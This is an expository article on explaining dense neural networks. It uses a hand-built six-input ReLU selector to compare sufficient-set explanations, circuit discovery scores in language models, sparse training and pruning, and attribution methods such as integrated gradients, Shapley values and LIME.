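# Faithful and sparse explanations of dense neural networks

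## What does it mean to explain a model that has no fixed sparse structure?

In machine learning, an explanation of a model's output is an account of what in the input, or inside the model, produced that output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes practical uses for explanations, such as helping a clinician check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence or helping a developer find the spurious cue behind a wrong prediction. It also cites United States lending law, which requires a creditor who refuses a loan to give the applicant the "principal reasons".

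An explanation of a model needs to be both short and accurate. For a scoring rule with three terms, printing the rule is enough. A large neural network may need all of its inputs and internal parts across its whole range of use, while any one output depends on only a few of them, and on different ones each time. Anyone explaining the network therefore has to select those few separately for each case, and the network's architecture doesn't show how many are needed or whether the selection is correct.

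### Weights, hidden units and ReLU

A model's features are the numbers it takes as input, such as income and age in a credit model or the brightness of each pixel in an image model. The simplest models multiply each feature by a weight, add up the products, and add one more number, the bias. A neural network repeats this in many small computing units. Those between the input and the output are called hidden units, and each one computes its own weighted sum and then applies a simple non-linear function to it. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the non-linear function, a network of any depth could do no more than a single weighted sum, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum.

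Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, starts from a network with one layer of hidden units. With ReLU as the bend, and m hidden units, it computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j \,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Here x is the list of features, w_j holds the weights from the features to hidden unit j, b_j is that unit's bias, and c_j is its weight in the output. Deeper networks feed one layer of hidden units into the next. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the data.

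A model has a *fixed sparse structure* if one small set of its features or parts accounts for its output on every input. A *dense* model has no such set, and nearly all of its weights are non-zero. In a ReLU network, a hidden unit whose weighted sum is negative outputs zero and adds nothing to the model's output on that input, but the same unit may be decisive on the next.

### A six-input selector

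One example is a network small enough to check by hand. It has six features, each either 0 or 1. Two are address bits, a1 and a2, and four are data bits, d0 to d3. The network outputs the data bit with index 2·a1 + a2. This function has long been known in computer science. Liu and Mande (2023) call it the Indexing function in *Instance complexity of Boolean functions*. In *A Layered Learning Approach to Scaling in Learning Classifier Systems* (2020), it appears as the 6-bit multiplexer, a test problem for learning programs, which receive the six bits without labels and have to learn which two form the address.

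Four hidden units are enough to compute it, and the output is their plain sum (every c_j is 1).

| Hidden unit | Address at which it can be non-zero | Value at a = (1,0), d = (0,0,1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| h0 = ReLU(d0 − a1 − a2) | (0,0) | ReLU(−1) = 0 |
| h1 = ReLU(d1 − a1 + a2 − 1) | (0,1) | ReLU(−2) = 0 |
| h2 = ReLU(d2 + a1 − a2 − 1) | (1,0) | ReLU(1) = 1 |
| h3 = ReLU(d3 + a1 + a2 − 2) | (1,1) | ReLU(−1) = 0 |

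Each unit works as a gate. In h2, for instance, a1 − a2 − 1 equals 0 at address (1,0). At every other address it is −1 or less, so adding a data bit of 1 cannot bring the sum above zero.

We can't remove any input, because each one affects the output in some cases. Flipping a data bit flips the output whenever the address picks that bit, as with d1 at address (0,1). The address bits matter too. In the table's last column, the address picks d2 and the output is 1. Flipping a1 changes the address to (0,0), which picks d0, and flipping a2 instead changes it to (1,1), which picks d3. Either flip changes the output to 0. We can't remove any hidden unit either. Without it, the network outputs 0 instead of 1 whenever the address picks that unit's data bit and the bit is 1.

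Yet for that one input, a = (1,0) and d = (0,0,1,0), half of the features can vary without affecting the output. If a1, a2 and d2 are fixed, then h2 stays at 1, the other three units stay at 0, and the output stays the same for all eight combinations of d0, d1 and d3. The set {a1, a2, d2} is a *sufficient set*, meaning that fixing its features keeps the output the same however the rest vary within a stated range, which here is 0 or 1 for each free bit. (Liu and Mande call this a certificate.) Flipping any one of a1, a2 and d2 on its own changes the output to 0, so no smaller set is sufficient, and neither is any other set of three.

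The selector is only a stand-in for a dense network. Half of the 24 weights between its features and its hidden units are zero, which would not happen in an ordinary trained network. But it does meet the other half of the definition of a dense network, that no small set suffices for all inputs. How far large trained networks behave this way is an empirical question.

### One output and the whole model

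Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define the contrast precisely. A set of features S is a local sufficient set for an input x if f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every input z, where f(x_S; z) is the model's output when the features in S keep their values from x and all the others take theirs from z. S is a global sufficient set if this holds for every x as well. Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has exactly one global sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. This set consists of every feature that is indispensable for some input, even if only one.

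The global list for the selector contains all six features. Locally, three features are enough for any of the 64 inputs, because fixing the two address bits and the data bit they select determines the output. Two features are never enough, because if both are address bits, the selected data bit can still change, and otherwise the address can still select an unfixed data bit.

Local explanations have their own difficulty, since one input can have many of them. The input with address (1,0) and d = (0,0,1,0) is a convenient example because it has only one. If all four data bits are 1 instead, then {a1, a2, d2}, {a1, d2, d3}, {a2, d0, d2} and {d0, d1, d2, d3} are each sufficient, and none can lose a member and stay sufficient. Bassan and colleagues show that in the worst case the number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of features.

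A decision tree, a chart of questions in which each answer leads to the next question, shows the same contrast. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) observe that a large tree can be hard to understand as a whole while any single prediction remains easy to explain, provided the path from root to leaf is short. Drawn as a tree, the selector has seven questions (one about a1, two about a2, four about the data bits), but each input meets only three. The tree also uses no more questions than necessary for any input. Liu and Mande cite a proof that, for the Indexing function, a procedure reading one bit at a time can match the smallest certificate on every input.

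The selector also has a good global explanation in words, which is that it looks up the data bit at a given address. A model with no fixed sparse structure can therefore have a simple description, but not one that is a short list of features or parts. We have a description of the selector because somebody designed the network to fit it. A trained network comes with no such description, and often the most anyone can hope for is a good explanation of one output at a time.

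### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes what the model computes, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticizes research on language-processing systems for repeatedly conflating the two. They are easy to confuse because an unfaithful explanation can still fit the example at hand. For instance, when the selector's input is a = (1,0), d = (0,0,1,0), someone might say that the output is 1 because one of the data bits is 1. This fits the example but is unfaithful, because changing the address to (0,0) while keeping the data the same changes the output to 0.

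Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. They also exclude human judgement from any test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Measuring whether users decide better with explanations than without them doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would decide better because nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The objection to human judgement seems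 sound for large trained networks, but it doesn't apply to toy models like the selector, whose computation is fully known, so it is useful to keep a toy model at hand.

Language models make the problem worse because they can write fluent explanations of their own answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the warning for these models and adds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore rely on proxies for faithfulness, each with its own assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models.

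Definitions of faithfulness differ. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues refer to its behaviour on a particular input, and an explanation can match the behaviour without matching the reasoning. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history without explicitly using race. Because race correlates with both, a second model that does use race could reproduce most of the predictions. Offered as an explanation ("the model predicts this arrest because the person is black"), the second model would misdescribe the first one's calculation. The selector is a milder case. Its decision tree and four-unit network agree on all 64 inputs, so {a1, a2, d2} is an accurate explanation of both, but the statement that h2 is the only active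 unit is true of the network and meaningless for the tree. An explanation in terms of features can therefore be entirely correct about behaviour without showing how the model computes it, and an explanation in terms of internal parts needs separate evidence.

A faithful explanation also doesn't show that the model is correct. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) stress in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that an explanation may be full and valid even when the model is wrong about the world. A developer needs such an explanation when trying to find a spurious cue that the model relies on.

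### Sparse models and sparse explanations

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin advises building models that people can read directly instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin argues that this often sacrifices little or no accuracy when the data are tables of meaningful features. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict rearrest. It uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well.

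Training for sparsity has greater drawbacks in language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. For simple tasks in Python code, they could then isolate a *circuit*, a subset of the network's parts and connections that does the task. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 parts and 9 connections. Across 20 such tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models of comparable quality. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that, unlike in dense models, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can each be explained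 individually. But for a network of a given size, more zeros meant worse prediction of text. Gao and colleagues call these networks extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best models. Even in these networks, each small circuit covers only one task, and other tasks have different circuits.

One way to explain a dense network is to train it further until it is sparse, then explain the sparse version. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, before and after such training. The match between the parts that mattered in each version was better than chance but limited, and the paper concludes that the extra training reorganises the computation as well as removing unimportant parts. Even if an explanation is faithful to the sparse version, it is therefore still a hypothesis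 about the dense original and needs to be tested there.

A *sparse explanation* is something else again: an explanation that names only a few features or parts, of a model that may be as dense as you like. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, give the example of a large loan that a bank refuses because the applicant has no credit history. The applicant has a job, a bank account and no criminal record, and the model takes all of this into account, but the missing history outweighs it. One feature explains the refusal, however many the model uses. (Their Sparse Explanation Value turns this idea into a count.)

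Rudin co-wrote that paper, which may seem odd, since Rudin (2018) holds that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". The argument is that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model. This is a good argument against using a simple model to stand in for a complicated one on every input, but it does not apply to an explanation of a single output. The selector's explanation {a1, a2, d2} is exactly right for the 8 inputs out of 64 that have a = (1,0) and d2 = 1, and it doesn't cover the other 56.

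### Few items, and accuracy about the model

An explanation of one output should thus name few items and be accurate about the model. The number of items is a rough measure of whether people can take in the explanation. Rudin, like Sun and colleagues, appeals to the old psychological estimate that a person can handle seven things at once, give or take two, but adds that sparsity is useful in some fields and not in others.

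Faithfulness and sparsity are each trivial to achieve alone. An explanation that names all six of the selector's features must be faithful, since fixing every input fixes the output, but it doesn't show which features mattered. If an explanation only has to be sparse, it can name any single feature, including d0, which is idle at the example input. Even d2, the best-looking single choice there, is not enough to fix the output, because only 20 of the 32 inputs with d2 = 1 give the output 1. For circuits, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes explicit that one has to define faithfulness before it makes sense to ask for the smallest faithful circuit.

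A list of features cannot be accurate on its own, because it is neither true nor false. Merry and colleagues do not count many feature scores as explanations for this reason, as the scores alone are not a hypothesis about the model. The list {a1, a2, d2} can be checked only when someone adds the claim that the output stays at 1 as long as these three features keep their values, whatever values the other three take.

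Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which inputs the phrase "whatever the other three do" covers. Dasgupta and colleagues remark that an explanation of an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Similarly, if the selector's a2 were always 0 in actual use, a1 and d2 would be sufficient for the example input, and the explanation would shrink from three items to two with no change to the network. The two-item explanation fails once inputs with a2 = 1 are allowed, because at a = (1,1) the output is d3, which may be 0.

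## Do dense networks use the same parts for every input?

The selector's designer gave each address its own hidden unit. The selector therefore needs all four hidden units across its 64 inputs, but only h2 on the example input, a = (1,0), d = (0,0,1,0). Nobody designs the parts of a language model for particular inputs, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether different inputs depend on different parts.

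### Circuits and the normalised score

Researchers usually describe a language model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, which carry information from earlier words of a text to later ones, and MLP blocks, which are layers of hidden units much like the selector's. Its edges are the routes by which one node's output reaches another. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers claim is enough for some task. To test the claim, they ablate everything outside the circuit, which means replacing the values there with uninformative ones, such as zeros, averages over many texts, or the values from a counterfactual prompt, which resembles the original but has a different correct answer.

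Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measure the result with a widely used normalised score:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is the model's margin for the correct answer over the counterfactual one. G is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same margin as the full model, and 0 means that it has the same margin as the empty circuit. Scores can also be below 0 or above 1.

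For the selector, let m be the output, and consider only inputs whose correct output is 1. If ablated units are set to zero, the circuit {h2} scores (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1 on the example input. Over all 32 inputs with output 1, its average output is 1/4, because the address selects d2 in only 8 of them, so its score falls to 0.25. Only the circuit with all four units scores 1 over all 32 inputs.

The score also depends on the value used to replace the ablated units' outputs. Each hidden unit averages 1/8 over the 64 inputs. If this average is the replacement value, then on the example input the empty circuit outputs 1/2 and {h2} outputs 1 + 3/8, for a score of 1.75. The network and the circuit are the same as before, but the three ablated units now add 3/8 that they don't add when the network runs normally.

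The score also becomes unstable when the full model and the empty circuit have nearly the same margin, because the denominator is then close to zero. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) describe a prompt on which a circuit of 31 edges missed the ideal score by 0.27 and a larger circuit missed it by about 80. They find that such extreme values usually come from tiny denominators and that the circuit's output may still be close to the model's, so a very bad score on one prompt is weak evidence against a circuit.

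### A good score can hide two mechanisms

The usual way to find a circuit is to estimate how much ablating each edge would change the margin on each prompt, average these estimates over all prompts, and keep the top edges. This returns one circuit even if the model handles different prompts differently.

Rai and colleagues found a circuit for each of two of their tasks, addition and entity binding, in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the top 5% of edges. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model must say what one of the boxes contains. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The model thus appears to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet a circuit of the same size, found on an even mixture of the two kinds of prompt, scored 0.92 on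 addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit, and 2% in neither. The selector shows the same effect, since the circuit {h1, h2} scores 1 on inputs with address (0,1) or (1,0) and output 1, although no input uses both units. A circuit can therefore score high because it contains enough parts for the prompts in the test, even if those parts don't form a single mechanism.

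### Variants of one task

Even when nobody mixes tasks on purpose, what people call one task may already be a mixture. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but keeping the rule for the right answer. They found a circuit for each variant, then tested it on other variants of the same task. A circuit failed to transfer if it scored worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain. The table shows the number of pairs of variants across Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-2 Small and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B.

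| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

(Indirect object identification asks the model to finish a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the keys to", where the answer is Mary.)

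A circuit's score could drop sharply when only the position of the object being asked about changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object on the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits for these two positions shared 41% of the edges that appeared in either, while circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60–76%.

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so these totals mostly describe one task. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, because one circuit may work on another's inputs only because it contains more components. In the selector, {h1, h2} works on every input that {h1} works on, but not the reverse. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction as their strongest evidence. Before looking for circuits, they also tried grouping prompts automatically by which edges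 seemed to matter for each one. This separated the two variants in all seven pairs. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were often no more distinct than circuits from a random split of the prompts.

There is good evidence that some variants of a task rely on different mechanisms, but much weaker evidence that most do. Sequence completion showed no failures.

### The same parts can carry different information

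A circuit found by averaging over prompts can't show how individual prompts differ. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying which earlier parts of the model caused each attention head to attend where it did. Their prompts for indirect object identification used 15 wordings and two name orders, with the person who receives the object named either first or second in the opening pair. Query circuits also explain one prompt at a time, but they must reproduce the model's errors as well as its correct answers.

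In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell cleanly into two clusters, one for each name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a research model of similar size, they formed a larger number of small clusters based on wording. So two small models trained to predict text can divide up the same task differently, and a researcher who varied only the wording would have missed the split by name order in GPT-2 Small.

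GPT-2's two clusters shared many parts. One, an attention head that copies the answer to the end of the sentence, received markedly different information in the two cases. When the answer was the second name, the head relied on a signal that seems to mark the second item of a pair. When the answer was the first name, that signal would have pointed to the wrong person, and the head used broader cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call its interpretations suggestive. Their method doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to produce a signal.

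Whether different inputs use the same parts of a network can depend on what counts as a part. Li and Subramani (2026) measured this on six tasks and five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. For each example, they kept the top 10% of parts and calculated what share of those were also in the top 10% for at least half the examples. The median share was 88.6% when the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were single hidden units. Sparse dictionaries, which rewrite a network's internal values in terms of learned directions, gave only a slightly higher share than single units in a preliminary test on one model.

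Heads and MLP blocks look stable across inputs partly because nearly everything the model does passes through them. Switching off another task's circuit of heads and blocks hurt a task almost as much as switching off its own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. For circuits of single units, the difference was 29.4 points. At this finer scale, dense networks look much more like the selector, using different units from one input to the next.

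### Do the methods cause the variation?

These findings depend on methods for finding circuits, and those methods are noisy. Li and Subramani compared two of them and found that their circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined heads and blocks. One of the methods gave circuits for two different tasks that overlapped more, at 56%. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a circuit depends on both the model and the estimation procedure. They show that resampling the prompts or changing a setting can give a very different circuit.

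A more basic objection is that a model may contain many circuits that do the same job. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits for indirect object identification, with a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier search. The search found two circuits that each chose the right name every time with everything else set to zero. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. If the same prompts can yield two nearly separate circuits, finding different edges for two kinds of prompt doesn't show that the model processes those prompts differently.

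A more informative test is whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt still works on another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) did this for prompts that differed in how common their words were, and transfer was high, at 0.81–0.99. As a control, the paper also describes models trained on a task in which a symbol at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy the answer from earlier in the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In the six models that had learned separate routes for copying and recall, circuits transferred well within a route and poorly across routes. The test can therefore detect a switch of mechanism, and it found little sign of one between common and rare words.

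Rai and colleagues also relied on transfer, so different edge lists alone can't explain the seven cases where transfer failed in both directions. But a failure to transfer doesn't prove that the model uses different parts. A circuit with a fixed number of edges may leave out an edge that matters slightly on one variant and a great deal on another, even if the model uses that edge on both.

Other evidence suggests that the variation comes from the models themselves. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of ablating each edge on individual prompts, and the effects still varied widely between prompts. Approximation error can't explain that variation, though the choice of counterfactual prompt might explain some of it. Wu and colleagues developed a more accurate way to score edges. With it, circuits were at least as stable as before across new prompts of the same format, but they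 still differed between formats. In GPT-2 Small, their circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups by format, and the two groups shared almost no edges.

Chen and colleagues identified three edges that seemed essential for indirect object identification. Removing these edges from circuits they had already found cut average accuracy to 52%, close to chance. When they searched again without the edges, they found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. But when they searched separately for each name order, they found good circuits without any of the three. Franco and colleagues found the same division by name order in GPT-2, using a very different method.

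Much of the variation in which edges appear therefore seems to come from the methods, though the models cause at least some of the variation in what works. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can be phrased in unlimited ways. That doesn't follow, because unlimited phrasings could still share a handful of circuits, and the formats in their example fell into two groups.

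### Networks made sparse

If dense networks spread each task over many parts, researchers can instead train networks that can't. Gao and colleagues did this with weight-sparse transformers, which have much smaller circuits. To find these circuits, they searched for the fewest nodes that could do a task while every other node stayed frozen at its average value over the training text. They also found that deleting only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance.

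One of these circuits measured how deeply a list of brackets was nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. This led to the prediction that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, which proved correct for both the circuit and the full sparse model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes, which hints that they may use a similar method.

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the smaller circuits on two of three tasks and found a weaker effect on the third, but also found serious problems with the search. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, though a sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed only about 10. Drori also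 searched for circuits using sentences about two people of opposite gender. Many of these circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, whereas the model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. The circuits that failed evidently relied on a shortcut that the model wasn't using.

Drori set the ablated nodes to zero and suspects that using averages, as the original work did, would have given larger but more faithful circuits. The criticism is of the search for circuits, so it leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. Wu and colleagues examined the models from Gao and colleagues on two coding tasks and again found different circuits for different formats, so sparse training doesn't remove the dependence on format either. Circuits for different formats overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks.

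Pruning, which deletes the least important weights of a trained network, takes less compute. If a simple computation lay hidden under redundant weights, pruning ought to expose it. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned a small image classifier, reset the surviving weights to their values from before training, and trained them again. After light to moderate pruning, the network's saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on the output, concentrated on fewer pixels. For one of two kinds of map, those pixels also mattered more to the model's accuracy. Heavier pruning made the visual concepts inside the network less distinct. Because retraining produces a new model with some of the old connections, its clearer maps are weak evidence of what the original was doing.

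*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) adds a control that was missing there by giving a dense model the same extra training without pruning. The models were vision transformers, which apply the language-model design to images. On most measures of single units and saliency maps, the extra training alone changed the results at least as much as deleting 70% of the weights did. Pruning did make the weights more modular, meaning that strong connections fell more neatly into separate groups. Most of this increase came from the pattern of deleted weights.

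Pruning did not simplify the computation behind the model's decisions. For each of 100 kinds of object, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about whether an image showed that object. These circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes in the dense model and 15.6–15.9% in the pruned ones, when they reproduced each model's decisions equally accurately. The pruned models' circuits had far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. Zhang hypothesises that training under a sparsity limit can organise a computation around that limit, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that has already formed. This would explain the contrast with Gao and colleagues' results, but nobody has tested it by training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch.

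Only 2.66% of the dense model's nodes belonged to at least 90% of its circuits, so less than half of each circuit was common to nearly every class. Pruning was more useful for testing these circuits. Zhang deleted 70% of the weights without retraining and, for one class at a time, restored only deleted weights inside that class's circuit. This undid 93% of the total damage to the model's confidence in the correct classes. Restoring equally many weights from other classes' circuits, or from random sets of nodes, undid at most 42%. For example, pruning reduced accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring weights in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%.

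## What do attribution scores for a single input measure?

A circuit explains an output in terms of the network's internal parts. More widely used tools explain it in terms of the input, by giving each feature an *attribution score*, a number for how much that feature contributed to one output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are as many unknown scores as features but only one output to divide among them, so infinitely many sets of scores add up to that output. To produce a single set, a method has to answer a narrower question. The common methods answer different questions, so they can disagree about the same output even when each is applied correctly.

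### The gradient

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when each feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. It doesn't require a reference input because it compares the input only with nearby inputs.

For a ReLU network, the gradient describes those surroundings exactly. Until some hidden unit switches on or off, which happens when its weighted sum crosses zero, the whole network amounts to a single weighted sum. So for any z close enough to x (leaving aside inputs where a unit is just at its switching point),

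$$f(z) = f(x) + \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x)\,(z_j - x_j)$$

with no error at all.

At the selector's example input, a = (1,0), d = (0,0,1,0), only h2 is on, so the output nearby is d2 + a1 − a2 − 1. The gradient is therefore +1 for a1, −1 for a2, +1 for d2 and 0 for the other data bits. (The selector's features are bits, but its formula also accepts the values in between.)

This formula happens to be right whenever a single bit of this input flips, but it can fail when two bits flip. If a1 and d2 both become 0, the formula gives −1, but the selector outputs 0 because h2 switches off. If a2 and d3 both become 1, the formula gives 0, but the selector outputs 1 because h3 switches on, and d3 now decides the output even though its gradient was 0. A large network has many more units that can switch, and the gradient at x contains no information about the weights that apply after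 they switch. This is one reason some methods average the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with a larger change, from a *reference input* x′ to the actual input x. The reference input stands for "feature absent" or "typical case", and for an image it might be solid black. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x and accumulates the gradient along the way:

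$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

The scores divide the difference in output, f(x) − f(x′), among the features that differ between the inputs x and x′. They add up to this difference, a property called completeness.

The selector's reference is the all-zero input, where the output is 0. Along the line from the reference to the example input, a1 and d2 both equal t and everything else stays at 0. The weighted sum in h2 is 2t − 1, so the output stays at 0 for the first half of the line and rises to 1 in the second. The gradients for a1, a2 and d2 are 0 in the first half and +1, −1 and +1 in the second, so their averages over the whole line are ½, −½ and ½. Multiplying these by the change in each feature (1, 0 and 1) gives scores of ½, 0 and ½.

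a2 gets a score of zero, although flipping it would change the output from 1 to 0. It already has its reference value, so it contributes nothing to the difference that the scores divide up.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP, the most popular version for machine learning, treats features as the players. Features arrive one at a time in some order, and each gets credit for the change in output when it arrives. Its score is the average credit over all possible orders. With n features in a set F, this is

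$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where v(S), the value function, is the output when only the features in S are present.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties that only Shapley values satisfy together. The scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never makes a difference gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. These properties determine unique scores only for a given v. A network can't run with features missing, so defining v requires a *fill-in rule* for what replaces them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common rules: use one reference input, draw replacements at random from the data while ignoring the features present, or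 draw them from cases that match those features. The two random rules agree in general only if the features are independent.

With the all-zero reference, the selector's Shapley values are again ½ for a1, 0 for a2 and ½ for d2. If a1 changes first, the address selects d2, which is still 0. If d2 changes first, the address is still (0,0), which selects d0. Either way, the output becomes 1 only when the second of the two changes, and each is second in half the orders.

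Using random replacements changes the scores. If all 64 inputs are equally likely, a1 and a2 each score 5/24 and d2 scores 7/24. The score for a2 now equals that for a1 because a2 is 1 in half the replacements, so keeping it at 0 helps to pick d2. The idle data bits get small negative scores because knowing that one of them is 0 lowers the average output while the address is still uncertain.

The third rule can give credit to a feature that the network ignores. Suppose the data contained a seventh feature that was always a copy of a1 and had no connection to any hidden unit. With replacements drawn from matching cases, a1 and its copy would both score 1/16, because knowing either tells you the other. If replacements were drawn without matching, the copy would score 0, but the calculation would run the network on inputs where a1 and its copy differ, which never occur in the data. The matching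 rule is better suited to measuring what a feature reveals about the output, and the other random rule to measuring what the network uses.

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that they cover all 2ⁿ subsets of n features and are NP-hard to compute in general, so a fast general method is unlikely. The selector has only 64 subsets, but a model with 30 features has more than a billion. A fast exact method exists for decision trees with one particular value function. For other models, people mostly use an approximation called KernelSHAP. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) say in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that no known result bounds its error.

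### Local linear fits

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. It generates altered inputs z, runs the network on them, and chooses a bias b and weights w that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\Big(f(z) - b - \sum_j w_j z_j\Big)^2$$

where π_x(z) is larger for inputs closer to x. The fitted weights are the scores. They belong to the weighted sum that best imitates the network within a neighbourhood, and the user chooses how wide that neighbourhood is. The reference enters through the altered inputs. For an image, LIME usually hides patches, and something has to fill the holes.

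The width strongly affects the weights for the selector. A fit to the example input and its six single-bit flips reproduces the gradient. If the altered inputs instead flip each bit with probability 0.1, the weights are 0.72 for a1, −0.72 for a2 and 0.81 for d2, with at most 0.09 for any other bit. A fit to all 64 inputs with equal weight gives ¼ to each data bit and 0 to each address bit, because across all inputs an address bit raises the output as often as it lowers it. If LIME hides features by setting them to zero and weights every combination equally, the scores for a1, a2 and d2 are again ½, 0 and ½.

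| Scores at a = (1,0), d = (0,0,1,0) | a1 | a2 | d0 | d1 | d2 | d3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, all-zero reference | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, all-one reference | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| Shapley, random replacements from all 64 inputs | 5/24 | 5/24 | −1/12 | −1/24 | 7/24 | −1/12 |
| Linear fit to all 64 inputs | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |

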